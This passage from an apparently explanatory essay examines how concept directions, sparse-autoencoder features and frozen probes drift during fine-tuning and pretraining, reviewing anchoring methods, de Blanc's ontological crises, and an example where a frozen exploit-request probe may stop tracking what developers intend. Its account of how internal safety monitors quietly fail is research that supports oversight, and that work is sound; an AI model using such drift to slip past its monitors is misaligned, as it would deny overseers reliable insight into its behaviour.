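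The theory also doesn't explain the retention. After five exact rounds at α = 0.5, the model's predictions would be 31 parts frozen copy to one part original. If the frozen copy is as damaged as the ordinary fine-tuned model in the table, matching it on every kind of prompt would have severely lowered the general scores too. But the model matched it only on the new task's inputs, and something about the gentler targets seems to have kept the damage from spreading to other prompts.

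### Small steps can add up to a large turn

Suppose a developer compares each checkpoint only with the one before and allows a concept direction to turn by at most 2° each time. The cosine similarity between consecutive directions is then always at least 0.9994. But if the direction turns the full 2° the same way every time, it will be 30° from its original position after 15 checkpoints, 60° after 30, and 90° after 45. A frozen probe along the original direction would measure 87%, 50%, and 0% of the concept's strength at those three points.

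That is the worst case. If each turn goes in a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, 45 turns add up to only about 13°, and the probe keeps 97% of its reading. Luo and colleagues found evidence of both steady and random movement in their models' weights, so a developer can't count on the movement being the harmless, random kind.

The frozen fine-tuned copy in Anchored Learning limits the model's total drift from the original within one task. If every step is exact, the model's predictions on the training inputs always lie between the original's and the frozen copy's, so they never end up further from the original than the frozen copy's are. But the frozen copy comes from unrestrained fine-tuning, so this limit can be high. The limit also applies only to outputs, so the hidden states can still rotate. Each new task needs a new frozen copy, which raises the limit again.

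Wang and colleagues used Anchored Learning to train one model on all three tasks in turn. Its accuracy on iGSM was 93.6% after the first task, 88.4% after the second and 70.0% after the third, so losses still accumulated. With the lower learning rate, accuracy fell much faster, from 93.0% to 62.2% and then 33.0%. They write that Anchored Learning also finished ahead on general benchmarks, but their averages are 51.8% for Anchored Learning and 52.3% for the lower learning rate. These figures are all accuracies. It would also be useful to know how far the concept directions turned over the same three stages, which a developer can easily check by keeping the original checkpoint and comparing every later one with it.

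### Does new learning fall outside the old dictionary?

An anchor on sparse-autoencoder features can't protect or represent anything missing from the autoencoder's dictionary. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) argues that fine-tuning adds a lot that the dictionary lacks. He fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on 10,000 instruction-following examples using LoRA adapters of four sizes, then subtracted the original model's hidden states from the new ones at six layers. When he reconstructed these differences with the original model's autoencoders, the errors were 13% to 146% larger than the differences themselves. New autoencoders trained on the differences had errors only 34% to 65% as large as the differences. On average, a feature in the new dictionaries had a cosine similarity of only about 0.07 with its closest match in the old one.

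These numbers are much weaker evidence than they look, because an autoencoder trained on whole hidden states isn't designed to analyze the differences between them. Suppose an old feature has a threshold of 5, and fine-tuning raises its strength from 8 to 10. The difference has a strength of 2, which is below the threshold, so the autoencoder gives the feature a strength of zero. If the strength instead falls from 8 to 6, the difference is −2, which the autoencoder can't represent because feature strengths can't be negative. It misses both changes, even though they lie entirely within the old dictionary.

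Prasanth K compares the cosine of 0.07 with zero, the expected value for a single pair of random directions. But the best match among 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.067, so 0.07 is close to chance. The angles between the two dictionaries' main subspaces average 74°, which is also close to the 77° expected for random subspaces.

So the new dictionaries are almost unrelated to the old one. LoRA may write in new directions, or the new autoencoders may never have settled on stable directions, which also happens when two autoencoders train briefly on the same model. Prasanth K names the lack of a comparison between two such autoencoders as a limitation. A more basic problem is that the fine-tuned models gave the same outputs as the original on test prompts, so it's unclear what they had learned.

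Galichin and colleagues ran the more natural test, passing whole hidden states through the old dictionary, and found that chat training raised the unexplained share by only 2–3%. So in ordinary fine-tuning, missing directions seem to be a smaller problem than old directions that the model uses in new ways.

### How features form and merge during pretraining

Pretraining changes a model far more than fine-tuning does. Ge and colleagues used crosscoders to follow features through 32 snapshots of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, from random weights to step 143,000. Some features exist at the start and mostly fade. Others begin to form around step 1,000, when feature directions change so sharply that they end up nearly at right angles to where they were before. After that, the features' directions change more slowly, and at the end of training they still clearly resemble the ones that formed early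 on. Most of these features last for more than 60% of the snapshots.

An anchor set before step 1,000 would have preserved very little worth keeping. A later anchor is safer, but it can still miss features that haven't formed yet. Features that respond to the previous token appear mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features that detect a repeated sequence appear mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) also find that concepts emerge at thresholds in both training time and model size.

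A feature can keep its meaning while its direction changes. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* reports that feature directions keep drifting after the features have recognisable meanings, and settle only late in training. Some of that drift may come from refitting the autoencoder at each checkpoint, which changes their directions even when the model has not changed.

A model can also come to rely on different features for the same task. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", Ge and colleagues found three features that were, in turn, the main influence on the verb. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied this kind of change in three models with about a billion parameters. They estimated how much removing each feature would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the effect.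 In Pythia-1B, a feature for plural nouns describing people had shares of 2%, 68% and 30% after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. A feature for prepositions had 99% of its effect at the last checkpoint. Accuracy hardly changed between the last two checkpoints, so a developer watching accuracy alone would have missed the change in features.

In the multilingual model BLOOM-1B, concepts merged across languages during training. Early on, the model often had separate features for each language, such as one that detected main verbs only in English. By the end, the features that mattered most for agreement overlapped much more between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, although the overlap had dipped partway through. Hindi and Arabic stayed more separate, and most of the features Hindi shared with the other languages were for punctuation. People labelled the features by hand and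 estimated their effects from gradients, so individual examples may be wrong.

Merging features is a useful kind of learning that some anchors would discourage. If one loss term holds the English feature in place and another penalizes any feature that starts firing on new inputs, together they penalize the model for using one feature to represent grammar that both languages share.

### When the old concept no longer fits

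de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes the same difficulty for an agent's goals. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists and how it behaves. Suppose a programmer tells an agent that knows classical physics to keep a room at a certain temperature, and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects. Its goal refers to things that its new model may not contain.

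de Blanc's solution is to translate. He looks for a map from states of the new model to states of the old one, and another map back, so that each model can stand in for the other. A good pair of maps lets the agent translate a state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, translate back, and get roughly what the new model would have predicted. The maps must also agree about what the agent will see. This identifies a state by its role, so it doesn't matter what label or position the state has.

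His test case is a corridor that the agent thinks has four squares. The agent wants to stand at the right-hand end, then learns that there are five squares. The best maps from ten attempts match each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and the new middle square corresponds about equally to the old second and third squares. The agent's goal is therefore still to stand at the right-hand end.

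The old concept would have carried over less cleanly if the agent's goal had been the second square from the left. Under the same map, the new second square gets a value of 1 and the middle square gets 0.503, and the old concept doesn't determine whether the middle square counts.

AI alignment researchers later called the broader task ontology identification, which means finding what in a learned model, if anything, corresponds to a concept that people defined in their own terms. The developer with the cyberattack probe could face a version of this task. Suppose the old chatbot represents every request for exploit code as (1, 0), and the probe reads the first entry. A better model might distinguish attackers from security staff testing their own systems. If it represents their requests as (1, 1) and (1, −1) respectively, the old probe still flags both. If it uses (1, 0) and (0, 1), the probe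 flags only the attackers' requests. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the developer wanted to catch all requests for exploit code or only attacks. The developer didn't have to decide this while the model represented both kinds of request the same way.

### Hold, translate or fit again

One argument for keeping the old concept fixed is that people have already checked it. Its labels and thresholds come from known examples, and scores from different checkpoints stay comparable if it doesn't change. Keeping it fixed doesn't have to prevent learning in the exploit example. If the penalty applies only to the first entry, the model can still put the new distinction in the second, which a penalty on the whole hidden state would also discourage. This favours narrow anchors like ProCon, although even ProCon impaired learning when its penalty stayed strong throughout training.

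Later layers may start to rely on the better distinction instead of the anchored entry, and the frozen probe would then measure a concept the model no longer uses.

Translation leaves the model free to learn, and it works well when the two models differ mainly in how they arrange the same concepts. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took autoencoders trained on one model and ran them on another that differed only in its random seed. They reconstructed the second model's activations less accurately than guessing the average would. A single fitted rotation raised the reconstruction score to between 0.85 and 0.99 for Pythia models. But a rotation preserves every angle, so it can't split one concept into two.

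de Blanc's pair of maps suggests a way to spot that case. If we translate the new middle square into the old model and back again, it returns to itself only 28% of the time, while the end squares return almost always. A developer could fit maps in both directions between two checkpoints and look for concepts that don't survive the round trip. His own method is too slow for large models, and a map that fits ordinary text well could still misplace a rare concept such as malware.

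Refitting the concept handles splits best, because new labelled examples can show which side of the new distinction each case belongs on. It also takes the most work and assumes that people can label the cases. de Blanc points out that programmers can assign values by hand only in an ontology they understand. If the model draws distinctions that its developers can't follow, they can't label the cases.

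For now, it seems sensible to hold single directions in place through short rounds of fine-tuning, and to refit the concept when fresh labelled examples show that it has split. Most anchoring experiments resemble those short rounds, typically using models with a few billion parameters and a few thousand examples to teach skills that the old concepts can largely describe. The pretraining studies follow models as they reorganise their concepts, but without an anchor. A direct test would be to resume training from an early public BLOOM checkpoint with the English features held in place, and see whether the features shared between languages still form.
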